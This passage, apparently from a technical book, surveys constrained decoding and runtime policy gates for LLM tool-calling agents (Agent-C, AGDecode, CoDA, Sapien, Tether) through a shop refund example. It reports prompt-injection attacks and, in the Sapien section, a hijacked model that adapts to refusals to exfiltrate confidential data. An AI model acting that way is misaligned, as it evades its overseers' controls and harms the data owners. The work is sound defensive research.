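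A crude solution is to start a new token at every symbol. The model then has to split familiar text into tokens in unfamiliar ways, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such misalignment can reduce accuracy significantly.

### What masking costs in speed

Checking the whole vocabulary at every step is slow. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) did this with a simple research prototype in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, and generation slowed from about 30 tokens a second to between 7 and 10.

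Current engines avoid most of this work. XGrammar, a widely used engine, determines in advance which tokens are always valid or always invalid at each position in the grammar. While the model is writing, XGrammar checks only the few tokens whose validity depends on what came earlier. The advance preparation becomes slow when every request brings a different set of tools. XGrammar-2 therefore reuses results for parts that several schemas share, prepares many positions only when the output reaches them, and runs the preparation while the model is computing. Li and colleagues report that XGrammar-2 prepares schemas more than six times as fast as earlier engines and adds almost nothing to total response time.

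In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) independently measured how much a JSON constraint slows generation. The constraint slowed two models with about 8 billion parameters by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on vLLM 0.23, a common serving program. In the worst case, throughput fell from 1,155 to 908 tokens a second.

Constraints can also save time. When the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next required field, an engine can insert it without running the model. On a set of function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per token for Guidance, an engine that does this, and 15.4 milliseconds for the same model without constraints. Outlines, another engine, took 30.3 milliseconds per token and needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. These figures date from early 2025, and the engines have changed since.

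### Why every completed output is valid

The guarantee holds because, by induction, the text after every step is the beginning of at least one valid output.

1. The empty text satisfies the claim as long as the format allows any output at all.
2. Suppose the text *s* satisfies it. If *s* is already a complete valid output, the parser permits the end marker. Otherwise some valid output continues *s*, and at least one token leads towards it, provided the vocabulary includes every single character. Some token therefore always remains.
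3. The mask keeps a token *x* only if *sx* is again the beginning of a valid output, so the claim still holds whichever token the model picks.

The parser allows the end marker only after a complete valid output, so every output that ends with the marker is valid. The proof, like Liu Yanglet and colleagues' safety theorem, does not depend on how the model behaves.

This assumes an exact mask. If the mask allows a token that violates the format, the output can be invalid. If the mask checks only that the next token causes no immediate error, the text can reach a point where no token fits. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that the software then has to backtrack.

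Most engines support only some of JSON Schema's many features, so their masks are not always exact. Geng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error, and empirical coverage if its outputs in a test comply with the schema. It has true coverage if its constraint permits exactly the outputs that the schema permits. Tests cannot establish true coverage, since a schema can have infinitely many valid outputs. Of about 10,000 real schemas, the best engine supported twice as many as the worst. The commercial services supported the fewest but complied very reliably with the schemas they accepted. An engine that accepts a schema but ignores its `maximum` would be more dangerous for the shop than one that rejects the schema. Running an ordinary schema validator on the finished call catches such violations with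 little extra work.

The output must also be complete. Serving software sets a maximum number of tokens, and a model that reaches it stops mid-sentence. In Verma's experiment on school mathematics problems, which used no format constraint, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2 percent of the answers, and a limit of 1,024 cut off 0.2 percent. Masking does not prevent these cutoffs. Suppose the limit cuts off a refund call after `"amount": 6`, when the agent was about to write 60. If the shop's software adds the missing fields and brackets, the customer may receive 6 euros. The gate should refuse any call that ended at the limit.

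Finally, the proof assumes that the model writes one token at a time from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so choices that are each permissible can conflict. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, but a model that chooses each character independently can produce "..". The paper's method instead samples from the joint distribution over all sequences that a finite automaton accepts. On a set of function-calling tasks, it raised the accuracy of one diffusion model from 63.9 to 71.5 percent and added less than 5 percent to the running time.

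### How masking distorts the choice

Masking checks whether a valid ending is possible after a token, but not how probable that ending is under the model. Suppose the shop adds a third destination, `pay_later`, for customers who bought on credit. The agent is about to refund an order paid by card, but the model most often writes PayPal, as two tokens, `pay` and `pal`. The first token is `pay` with probability 0.9 and `card` with probability 0.1. A valid ending follows `pay` with probability only 0.01, because the model nearly always continues with `pal`, but follows `card` with probability 0.9.

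The mask must allow `pay` because it can begin `pay_later`. It then removes `pal`, which leaves only `_later`. The agent therefore chooses a pay-later refund 90 percent of the time, although the model assigned it a probability of only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. A valid card refund had a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, ten times as high. If the shop let the model write freely and kept only the valid outputs, about 9 percent of them (0.009 / 0.099) would be `pay_later`.

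| Destination | Written freely | With masking | Valid free outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pay_later` | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| `card` | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| invalid | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

Masking slightly raises the probability of the correct refund, from 0.09 to 0.10. An exact mask cannot make any valid output less probable, because the formula divides each step's probability by a number no greater than 1. Masking does harm by turning most of the invalid outputs into well-formed refunds to the wrong place. Without the mask, the gate would have refused the invalid outputs and the agent could have tried again.

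Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the effect in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and without constraints it complied about 90 percent of the time. They then used masking to impose a grammar that accepts only 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1, and 30 percent of the outputs ended in 1. The model often began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

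### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues proposed a different target, grammar-aligned decoding, in which every output must be valid and valid outputs must keep the relative probabilities that the model gave them. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the same goal as an equation. For any two valid outputs *s* and *s*′, the ratio of their probabilities under the decoder should equal *p*(*s*) / *p*(*s*′), their ratio under the model.

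To reach this target, the decoder has to weight each token by its prospects:

*Q*(*x* | *s*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *s*) · *c*(*sx*),

where *c*(*sx*) is the probability that the model, writing freely after *sx*, would end with a valid output. Ordinary masking amounts to replacing *c* with 1 whenever it is above zero. The distortion is therefore small if every likely token has similar prospects, as when the model already knows the format well. Computing *c* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical for a neural network.

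The simplest way to match the target probabilities is to generate without restrictions and discard invalid outputs. With the probabilities above, this takes about ten attempts on average, and for long outputs in a strict format it can take far too many. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns from its attempts instead. It begins with ordinary masking. Producing `pay_later` reveals that 99 percent of the probability after `pay` goes to invalid outputs, so ASAp multiplies the weight of `pay` by 0.01. The chance of choosing `pay` falls from 90 to about 8 percent. After ASAp also produces `card` and corrects that weight, the chance of choosing `pay` settles at the target of 9 percent.

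A real output has many more branches. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) cites Park and colleagues' results, in which ASAp could need thousands of samples before it began to converge. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate *c* from the candidate token and the states of the parser and lexer, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, the resulting distribution was four to five times closer to the target than the one masking produced, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself with the mask switched on, rewarding good complete outputs.

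For an organization with a gate, the easiest remedy is probably to list the permitted destinations in the agent's instructions, so that the model seldom starts writing one that the format forbids. Even a decoder perfectly aligned with the model would only restore the model's relative probabilities for valid calls, so if the model gives the wrong amount the highest probability, the decoder will too.

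### Measurements of format and correctness

Verma tested tool calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments without running it. Each model answered 40 items per category in each of five runs, both with and without a schema. The last column shows results from a separate category in which no available tool suits the request, so the model should call none.

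| Model | Valid format: free → schema | Correct call: free → schema | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.845 → 1.000 | 0.520 → 0.575 | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.555 → 0.555 | 0.790 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.545 → 0.545 | 0.460 |

For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised format validity by 0.155 and accuracy by 0.055. In 200 calls, that would be 31 more that parse but only 11 more that are correct. Verma suggests that these 11 already had the right content and were only badly formatted. The other two models always produced valid calls, and the schema changed nothing, as the theory predicts. The book does not record which version of the scoring program or which items it used, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Similarly, in Habib and colleagues' policy translations, the grammar made every output compile but barely improved agreement with the human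 annotator.

A constraint can help more when it contains information the model lacks. Maninger and colleagues translated the machine-readable documentation of web services into regular expressions that permit only existing addresses, methods and parameters. They gave 24 open models 395 tasks involving Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack, ran the generated code in an isolated environment, and compared each request with the correct one. One model could not run with constraints because of an internal fault.

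The constraints reduced illegal addresses, methods and arguments to zero. With them, average correctness was 28 percent when the model wrote the whole request and 57 percent when it received the address and supplied only the arguments. Without them, the averages were 13 and 26 percent, but these cover a somewhat different set of models because the researchers left out any that produced no runnable code. Even with the constraints, many requests that fully matched the documentation did the wrong thing. Among models that produced any runnable code, the share of code that ran also fell from 92 to 81 percent for whole requests. The researchers suspect that the distortion from masking caused this drop. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

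*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports that small models gave fewer right answers when they had to follow a strict schema. Three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters each attempted 1,000 small problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects under several output modes. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5 percent of the outputs were valid and 19.7 percent contained the right answer. A strict schema with a field only for the answer raised validity to 100 percent, but right answers fell to 11.0 percent. Some of the right answers in the first mode were in unusable JSON, so the share of outputs that were both valid and right fell only from 12.0 to 11.0 percent. Valid outputs with a wrong answer rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent, so failures that a parser would have caught now passed it.

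In a second test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All outputs were valid in both modes, but 91.5 percent of the entries were correct with the prompt alone, compared with 48.0 percent with the strict schema. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong durations, such as a valid 180-minute entry for a requested 30-minute meeting.

An exact mask should not produce this result, because it removes nothing from the output of a model that already writes only valid outputs. The cause is probably elsewhere in the setup, perhaps an engine that enforces one order of fields or a parser that tolerated extra text in the free mode. Ray also found that the accuracy of one model, SmolLM2, changed with the serving program under the same schema, which supports this explanation. In the main test, SmolLM2 did better with the schema than without it. The study uses synthetic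 tasks and models of at most 3 billion parameters, so it does not show how large the effect is for the models that companies now use as agents.

Restricting the format can make larger models less accurate too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work by Tam and colleagues in which formats such as JSON weakened reasoning. Verma measured the effects of asking for JSON and enforcing it separately, using 200 school mathematics problems and five runs per model. Asking for JSON raised accuracy for two models and lowered it by 3.4 points for the third. Enforcing a grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that constraints improved accuracy by up to 4 percent, even on problems of this kind.

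The results may differ because some formats leave no room for reasoning. A model that solves a problem step by step needs somewhere to write the steps, and a schema with a single answer field doesn't provide it. In a small study of four models, Ray measured 26.8 percent correct answers with an answer-only schema, 36.5 percent when the schema also had a field for the reasoning, and 40.7 percent when the model reasoned freely first and formatted the answer afterwards. Ray's advice is to "reason free, constrain late". *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) adds that the benefit of a constraint depends on how closely it matches the language the task requires. With a good match, a 2-billion-parameter model gained more than one with 32 billion.

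For the refund agent, this means deciding in free text which order to refund and how much, and applying the schema only to the call. The format must also let the agent make no call. Mistral-7B called a tool in more than half of the cases where none was suitable, even though it was free to decline. If the shop forced every reply into the refund schema, a customer who only asked when the lamp would arrive would get a refund they hadn't requested, in the correct format.

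## Enforcing rules on history and meaning during generation

A fixed schema cannot enforce R1 or R3, because a call that complies in one conversation may break the rule in the next. The shop could write a new schema before each call and set the maximum amount to whatever remains of the customer's 200 euros. This works only if the software can identify the customer before the agent writes the call. But the agent names the order inside the call, and the order determines the customer, the remaining allowance and the permitted cards.

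### Completing a trace lawfully

To enforce such rules during generation, a decoder needs the trace and the tool state, which is the current data in the systems behind the tools, such as who owns an order. It also needs a test that works on unfinished traces, because the conversation is still going on.

Masking asks whether the text so far is the beginning of a valid output. The same question applies to a trace *τ* and a specification *Ψ*:

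is there a continuation *ρ* such that *τ* followed by *ρ* satisfies *Ψ*?

If the agent reads an order before confirming the customer's identity, it can no longer comply with a rule that requires confirming identity first, because later events cannot change what came first. If the shop also requires a confirmation email after every refund, the trace does not satisfy this rule immediately after a refund, but the agent can still comply by sending the email. A decoder that required every rule to hold after every step would therefore block all refunds.

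### R1 in Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to tool calls in a system called Agent-C. Its rule language has five basic forms, which developers can combine with "and", "or" and "not".

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition |
| Exists | At least one call to a tool meets a condition |
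| Before | Whenever the agent calls one tool, it has already made a matching call to another |
| After | Whenever the agent calls one tool, it later makes a matching call to another |
| Seq | The agent calls one tool and later another, with matching arguments |

R1 would look like this:

```
before(
  read_order(order = o), True,
  f: confirm_identity(customer = c),
  output(f) == "confirmed" && state(owner(o)) == c
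)
```

`True` means the rule covers every order. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists". The result is essentially the earlier formula for R1, with a lookup of the order's owner.

The tool's developer supplies a read-only function that gets the owner from the shop's data. Such functions matter because the trace may not contain the fact that a rule depends on. A rule can also use the output of an earlier call, but not that of the call under review, because the tool has not run yet.

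The policy in Kamath and colleagues' retail test contains a rule almost identical to R2. Their formula accepts a refund if the payment method matches the order or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the second condition does not check whether the card is on the customer's account. A refund to an invented gift card would pass unless the refund tool itself checks this.

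To check R3, Agent-C, like Cedar and Dogwood, needs the day's total from the shop's ledger, which it gets through a function that the shop supplies. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data in the meantime, but this can fail when a shop has many simultaneous conversations. In two chats with the same customer, the agent could read a total of 100 euros both times and approve a refund of 80 euros in each.

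### The solver query and the retries

When a model's token probabilities are available, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text instead of a number, the software deletes that argument and the model writes it again.
3. Once the arguments are complete, the software reads the tool state that the rules require and adds the call to the trace. It then asks Z3, a widely used SMT solver, whether the trace and the specification can both be true.
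4. If the solver finds that they can, the call runs and its output joins the trace. Otherwise the software deletes the call back to the tool's name, and the model tries again, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.

The paper's introduction also mentions checking part of a call, but in the algorithm the solver receives only calls with complete arguments, although the trace is still unfinished.

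Suppose a customer asks where order 481207 is, and the agent immediately writes a call to read it. The trace contains no earlier identity check, and no later step can add one before the call. The solver finds the formulas contradictory, so the software deletes the call. On the next attempt the agent writes an identity check, which no rule forbids. The agent can then read the order only if the identity service returns "confirmed", rather than "no match", for the customer who owns it.

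In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles. The agent tried to read the order before identifying the customer, and Agent-C rejected the call. The agent then looked up the customer by name and postcode and completed the exchange. Under DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge whether the agent follows a policy written in English, the agent read the order at once and disclosed details to a customer it had not identified.

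Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver confirms within two minutes that the formulas can be true together. A timeout therefore leads to a rejection, which can block a compliant call but never lets a forbidden one through. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C inserts a call to a harmless tool that records an error message with the possible reasons. The message becomes part of the model's next input, and the agent can try something else.

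When the agent writes a final reply instead of a call, the solver checks whether the rules allow the trace to end there. If a required confirmation email has not been sent, the session ends in an error state. Agent-C can therefore block a forbidden call but cannot make the agent carry out a required one. The solver also does not check whether the required step will work, so it accepts a refund as long as a later email is logically possible, even if the mail server is down.

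Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after adding any call that Agent-C returns. Agent-C returns only calls that the solver has accepted, except for the error call, which no rule mentions. A second theorem extends the result to whole sessions, but only if they do not end in the error state.

### Models with hidden probabilities

Commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens, so Agent-C cannot delete and rewrite part of a call from these models. Instead, it acts as a gate with automatic retries. It waits for the complete call, runs the same solver query and sends the whole prompt again if the call fails the check.

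Kamath and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Conformance was 100 percent with both, because they share the solver query that provides the guarantee. With partial rewriting during generation, the model completed 42.1 percent of retail tasks and wrote an average of 359 tokens per call. With full retries, it completed 36.5 percent and wrote an average of 600 tokens per call.

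### Agent-C's results on τ-bench

The main evaluation used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, which Yu and colleagues used. The Agent-C researchers added 17 attacks in each setting, such as a customer trying to cancel somebody else's order. The table shows the results without and with Agent-C, in percent.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
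| Conformance, retail tasks | 93.0 → 100 | 91.9 → 100 |
| Conformance, airline tasks | 70.0 → 100 | 71.3 → 100 |
| Conformance, retail attacks | 23.5 → 100 | 70.6 → 100 |
| Conformance, airline attacks | 47.1 → 100 | 78.4 → 100 |
| Task success, retail | 76.5 → 80.5 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| Task success, airline | 42.0 → 43.5 | 38.0 → 42.8 |

The paper's main result is that conformance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The starting values match an average over all 199 tasks, so they combine tasks involving ordinary customers with tasks involving attackers. On ordinary retail tasks, both models already followed the policy more than 90 percent of the time.

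The headline task success rate rises from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. Weighting the table's rows by the number of tasks gives lower rates but gains of a similar size, from 66.1 to 69.3 percent for Claude and from 61.0 to 64.3 percent for GPT-5. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the policy, so part of the gain may come from tasks that the unguarded agent also completed, but by breaking a rule.

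Without a guard, three open Qwen3 models conformed to the rules in 37.79 percent of cases on average. They conformed in 73.8 percent with DynaGuard, 82.27 percent with AgentSpec, and 100 percent with Agent-C. AgentSpec enforces hand-written rules with triggers and conditions, but these rules cannot refer to the tools' data. In one test, an agent under AgentSpec identified a customer correctly and then tried to read another customer's order. On ordinary airline tasks, however, the largest Qwen3 model completed more with AgentSpec (38.7 percent) than with Agent-C (35.8 percent).

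The significance of the 100 percent score depends on the specification used for scoring. The researchers encoded the benchmark's written policies in Agent-C's language and analysed each trace after the run. In describing the metric, they do not specify whether they scored the traces against those same formulas or an independent encoding. If they used the same formulas, a perfect score follows from the theorem, as long as the program has no bugs and the sessions end normally. The score would then confirm that the implementation works, but could not reveal a mistranslated rule. The harm score of zero adds little, because the paper counts harm only when a harmful task is completed in violation of the policy.

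Another experiment illustrates the risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policies into Agent-C rules, and Qwen3-8B, using these rules, again reached 100 percent conformance on the ordinary retail tasks. Kamath and colleagues print a human-written and a Claude-written version of the rule for reading a customer's details and describe both as correct. The human version requires the customer in the call to be the one the agent has identified. Claude's version has a wildcard there, which seems to let the agent identify one customer and read another's details. R1 would have the same gap without its repeated *c*. Ordinary customers rarely ask for somebody else's data, so these tasks would be unlikely to expose the error.

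Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are from 2025, and newer models may break the rules less often without a guard, but the theorem does not depend on the model. Ordinary tasks on the largest Qwen3 model took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

### Constraints on what a program does

Some agents write programs instead of single calls. The shop's agent might write a script that refunds everyone affected by a faulty delivery. A decoder then has to account for what the program could do when it runs.

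Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, give this unfinished program in the language C:

```
void foo(int num) {
  int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
  *x = 16 / num;
```

The program allocates memory and stores the result of a division there. The allocation can fail, leaving `x` null, and `num` can be zero. The code is syntactically valid C, but nothing the model writes afterwards can remove either fault. A decoder that enforces these safety rules would have to block the third line until the model has written the missing checks.

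Earlier decoders could enforce particular properties, such as the correct use of types. ChopChop, which Nagy and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets developers program the property themselves. As Maghera and colleagues describe it, ChopChop represents all the syntax trees that could still result from the text so far. A syntax tree shows how a program divides into statements and expressions. The developer writes functions that remove the trees that violate the property, and ChopChop then checks whether any tree remains. This is called the realizability question, which is the completability test applied to a program's meaning.

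Maghera and colleagues, who propose a rival system called AGDecode, argue that this representation handles numbers badly because ChopChop would need a separate symbol for each combination of variable values to distinguish states by those exact values. AGDecode leaves such reasoning to a solver. It attaches properties to the parts of the syntax tree, such as the type of an expression or the list of known variables, and puts a placeholder wherever the model has not yet written anything. It then translates the tree into logical constraints, and the solver checks whether the placeholders can be filled so that the whole program is valid.

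In a small language from the paper, text can be stored in a variable but not added, and a sum never has the type of text. After `str foo = "bar"`, the grammar allows a plus sign because an expression may be a sum. AGDecode would exclude the plus sign because no continuation after it would give `foo` a value of the right type.

The paper's main theorem states that AGDecode is sound and complete relative to an ideal solver, meaning one that always returns yes or no, and returns yes exactly when a valid completion exists. The researchers checked the core of the theory with Rocq, a proof assistant. Real solvers sometimes return "unknown", and no solver can answer every question about the behaviour of programs in general. AGDecode can treat "unknown" as a no, which keeps it sound but may exclude a good token. It can also let the model continue and check again when more of the program exists. For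 an agent, continuing is acceptable only if the program cannot run until a later query has returned a definite answer.

Maghera and colleagues tested the system on C programs with rules against invalid pointers, division by zero and the use of uninitialized variables. They describe the added computation at regular program boundaries as modest.

A completability test identifies which tokens are permissible, but not which of them leads to a good program. SEM-CTRL, another method from 2025, attaches logical conditions to its grammar rules and adds a search. The decoder tries several permitted continuations, scores the complete outputs and favours the tokens that led to good ones. This reduces the risk that masking forces the model into a valid but poor answer, but it requires generating many continuations for each output.

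### Policies inside a diffusion model

Diffusion language models offer a different point of control because they revise the whole output in repeated steps. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) uses this in CoDA, a system designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page or a message.

CoDA works with a policy for each task, which lists the permitted tools and can restrict sensitive arguments such as recipients. The policy is fixed before the agent reads any outside text. At each step the model predicts a probability for every token at every position. CoDA takes the most probable tokens as a provisional call and finds the parts that the policy governs. It then replaces the prediction *p* with the closest one that the policy allows:

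*p̃* = argmin D(*y* ‖ *p*) over all *y* that the policy permits,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a single position with a fixed set of permitted tokens, the result is the same as masking.

When a name spans several tokens, restricting each position separately could let the model combine parts of different names. Cardei and colleagues give the example of two permitted recipients, Alice and Bob, whose names split into "Al" and "ice" and into "B" and "ob", so the model could write "Alob". CoDA prevents this by storing the permitted names as a tree of token sequences and allowing only combinations that form a complete name. When it corrects a tool's name, it also reopens the old tool's arguments so that the model can write new ones.

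Cardei and colleagues compared given policies with inferred ones. People produced the given policies by revising a model's draft over several rounds, sometimes using test results, so the researchers treat them as a best case. One of three language models wrote each inferred policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, and nobody corrected it. An attacker program then rewrote its injection up to 100 times per scenario, using feedback from each attempt. The table gives results in percent for DiffusionGemma on the four parts of AgentDojo. The ranges cover the three models that wrote the inferred policies.

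| | Slack | Workspace | Travel | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeding, no policy | 95.2 | 28.6 | 74.1 | 77.8 |
| Attacks succeeding, given policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks succeeding, inferred policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0–12.5 |
| Tasks completed, no policy | 62.9 | 50.0 | 25.2 | 54.2 |
| Tasks completed, given policy | 66.7 | 51.7 | 68.8 | 44.4 |
| Tasks completed, inferred policy | 48.1–51.9 | 45.8–54.2 | 60.0–65.7 | 50.7–54.9 |
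| Tasks completed, given policy at last step only | 35.5 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 0 |

The same enforcement stopped every attack under the given policies but missed about a tenth of Banking attacks under the inferred ones, so the failures come from the inferred policies. One likely cause is that the Banking restriction on recipients takes its permitted values from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number is in a file, the restriction has no values to check against, so it switches off. With a second diffusion model, LLaDA-2 Mini, no attacks succeeded under the given policies either. Under the inferred policies, up to 13.9 percent of attacks succeeded on Banking, and 3.7 percent succeeded on Slack with two of the three policy writers.

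When CoDA applied the given policy only at the last step, attacks still succeeded just 1.6 percent of the time on Slack and never elsewhere. But the agent completed fewer tasks, because a late correction leaves the rest of the call unchanged. In both this experiment and the comparison of Agent-C's two versions, steering the model during generation mainly helped the agent complete more tasks. Neither experiment is evidence against an ordinary gate, however. The last-step version forces the finished text to comply, while a gate would reject the call and let the agent start again.

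CoDA would meet only some of the shop's needs. It can restrict tools, arguments, links and the origin of information, but not running totals, so it could not enforce R3 by itself. It also treats the user's request as trustworthy, but the shop's user is the customer, and a policy inferred from the thief's message might well authorize a refund to the thief's gift card. The shop would have to write the policy from its own rules and records.

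### What remains after the call

After Agent-C accepts a refund, the payment service receives an ordinary tool call that an unguarded agent could also have written. An auditor who sees only the call cannot tell whether a solver checked it, which rules applied, or what the ledger contained at the time.

The decoder holds evidence of compliance only briefly. When a solver finds that formulas can be true together, it can supply an example, here a lawful way to complete the trace. For R1, the essential part of that example is just the position of the successful identity check. If the shop kept this result together with the trace, the tool state the solver used, and the exact version of the rules, a separate program could check the decision without running the model again. Without such a record, the auditor has to trust the shop's statement that the decoder was switched on.

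## Checking a finished action with a policy engine or solver

A policy engine or solver can check a tool call once it is complete, without constraining how the model writes it. This works with any model, and the checker can look up the facts the rules depend on before the call runs. For a refund, depending on what it checks, it may show that the payment complies whatever happens next, or only that compliance is still possible. A log may record both results as "allowed".

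### From the call to the verdict

Suppose the refund agent writes a call to refund 60 euros for order 481207 to the card that paid for it. The shop's gate would proceed as follows:

1. The surrounding program passes the call to the gate instead of the payment service.
2. The gate extracts the order number, amount and destination, and ignores any justification that the agent has added.
3. It fetches the facts from the shop's own systems: who owns the order, which card paid for it, whether the identity service confirmed that customer before the agent read the order, and how much the customer has received today.
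4. It evaluates the rules.
5. It allows the call, denies it or escalates it to a member of staff. If it allows the call, it reserves the amount and the highest possible fee in the ledger and forwards exactly the values it checked.
6. When the payment service responds, the gate replaces the reserved fee with the actual one. After a denial, it returns a reason to the agent.

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect their policy engine to an agent through three functions that cover most of this procedure. One installs the policy at the start of the task, one checks a proposed call without changing anything, and one records the result after an allowed call has run. Checking and recording are separate because a rule such as R1 depends on what the identity service returned.

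Sapien's denial message names the failed argument and includes the condition's source code. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office tasks with more than 600 tools, Sapien blocked 233 calls over 108 tasks, and the agent resolved 84 percent of these blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo's shorter tasks, the agent followed only 17 of 54 denials with an allowed call. The blocked call there was usually the one that changed something, such as the amount of a scheduled payment, and the agent had no other way to make that change.

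A hijacked agent can learn from refusals too. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the task of smuggling confidential data from a simulated company network to the public internet. After the gate refused to let it read the database from the public side, the model switched to the internal network and, in the sixth round, read the data as the rules allowed. The gate then marked the session as tainted and refused every later attempt to reach the public network. Informative refusals are therefore safe as long as the rules also hold against someone who knows them.

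Extracting arguments is easy for a refund but not for a shell command. One cannot tell from the command `python report.py` which files the script reads or where it sends them. The system in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. From these it infers actions such as "copy this file" or "upload that one". If the policy permits the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both. The inference is cautious. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy even if the two files are unrelated. The shop cannot use this method for refunds because it cannot first run the payment in a disposable copy of the customer's bank.

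### What a gate can enforce

A gate of this kind follows a single trace as it grows and can only refuse the next step. The computer scientist Fred Schneider described the limits of such monitors in 2000. According to Sistla and colleagues' summary of his result, they can enforce only safety properties of individual traces. Every trace that violates a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and no later step can repair the violation.

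*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) calls such a beginning a bad prefix. In its main example, a security firm lets an agent test a client's website with at most 10,000 requests. The 10,001st request would complete a bad prefix, so the monitor refuses it and the trace still complies. R1 and R3 have the same form. The refund that takes a customer over 200 euros completes a bad prefix, and so does reading an order before the identity check.

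No finite sequence of actions violates a duty to do something eventually, such as answering every complaint, because the agent can always comply later. The gate therefore never has a step to refuse. Tiffany and colleagues exclude such rules, which are called liveness properties. If an attacker persuades the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden call, so Sapien does not intervene.

With a deadline, the duty becomes a safety property. If the shop requires an answer within 48 hours, the violation is final once 48 hours pass without one. The gate still cannot prevent it by refusing a call, because there is no call to refuse. The shop needs something that acts, such as a scheduler that alerts a member of staff after 40 hours. It could also make the duty a condition of a later action, for example by blocking new refunds until the confirmation email for the last one has gone out, or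 build the email into the refund tool. David and colleagues note that monitors that can edit a trace, not just suppress steps, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, but their own system does not rely on this.

Some rules concern several traces at once. Suppose the shop forbids the agent to let a customer's nationality influence a refund. Showing a violation would take two conversations that differ only in the customer's nationality but end differently. Sistla and colleagues say that Tether cannot give precise guarantees for such rules.

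### Consistent with the rule or guaranteed by it

Even a safety property is hard to check if a value is still unknown. Suppose the shop starts accepting foreign cards, for which the payment company charges a fee of 0 to 15 euros that it announces only after the refund. A customer has already received 120 euros today, and the agent proposes 70 more. With fee *f*, the total will be 190 + *f*. R3 allows 200, so the refund complies with R3 only if *f* is at most 10.

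The gate could use an SMT solver to check whether the facts, the refund and R3 can all be true together. The solver would return that they can, with an example in which the fee is 5 euros and the total is 195. But the facts also allow a fee of 15 euros, which would bring the total to 205 and break R3. Passing this check therefore doesn't guarantee that the refund complies with R3.

Let *F* stand for the facts, including 0 ≤ *f* ≤ 15, *A* for the action and *R* for the rule. The gate can put two different queries to the solver:

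| Query | If satisfiable | If unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| *F* ∧ *A* ∧ *R* | At least one compliant case exists | The action is certain to break the rule |
| *F* ∧ *A* ∧ ¬*R* | At least one violating case exists | The action is certain to satisfy the rule |

Compliance is proved only if the second query, which negates the rule, is unsatisfiable. For the refund of 70 euros, any fee above 10 euros satisfies this query, so compliance is not proved. For a refund of 60 euros, only a fee above 20 euros would break the rule, and the facts exclude such a fee. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the gate can allow the refund before anyone knows the fee.

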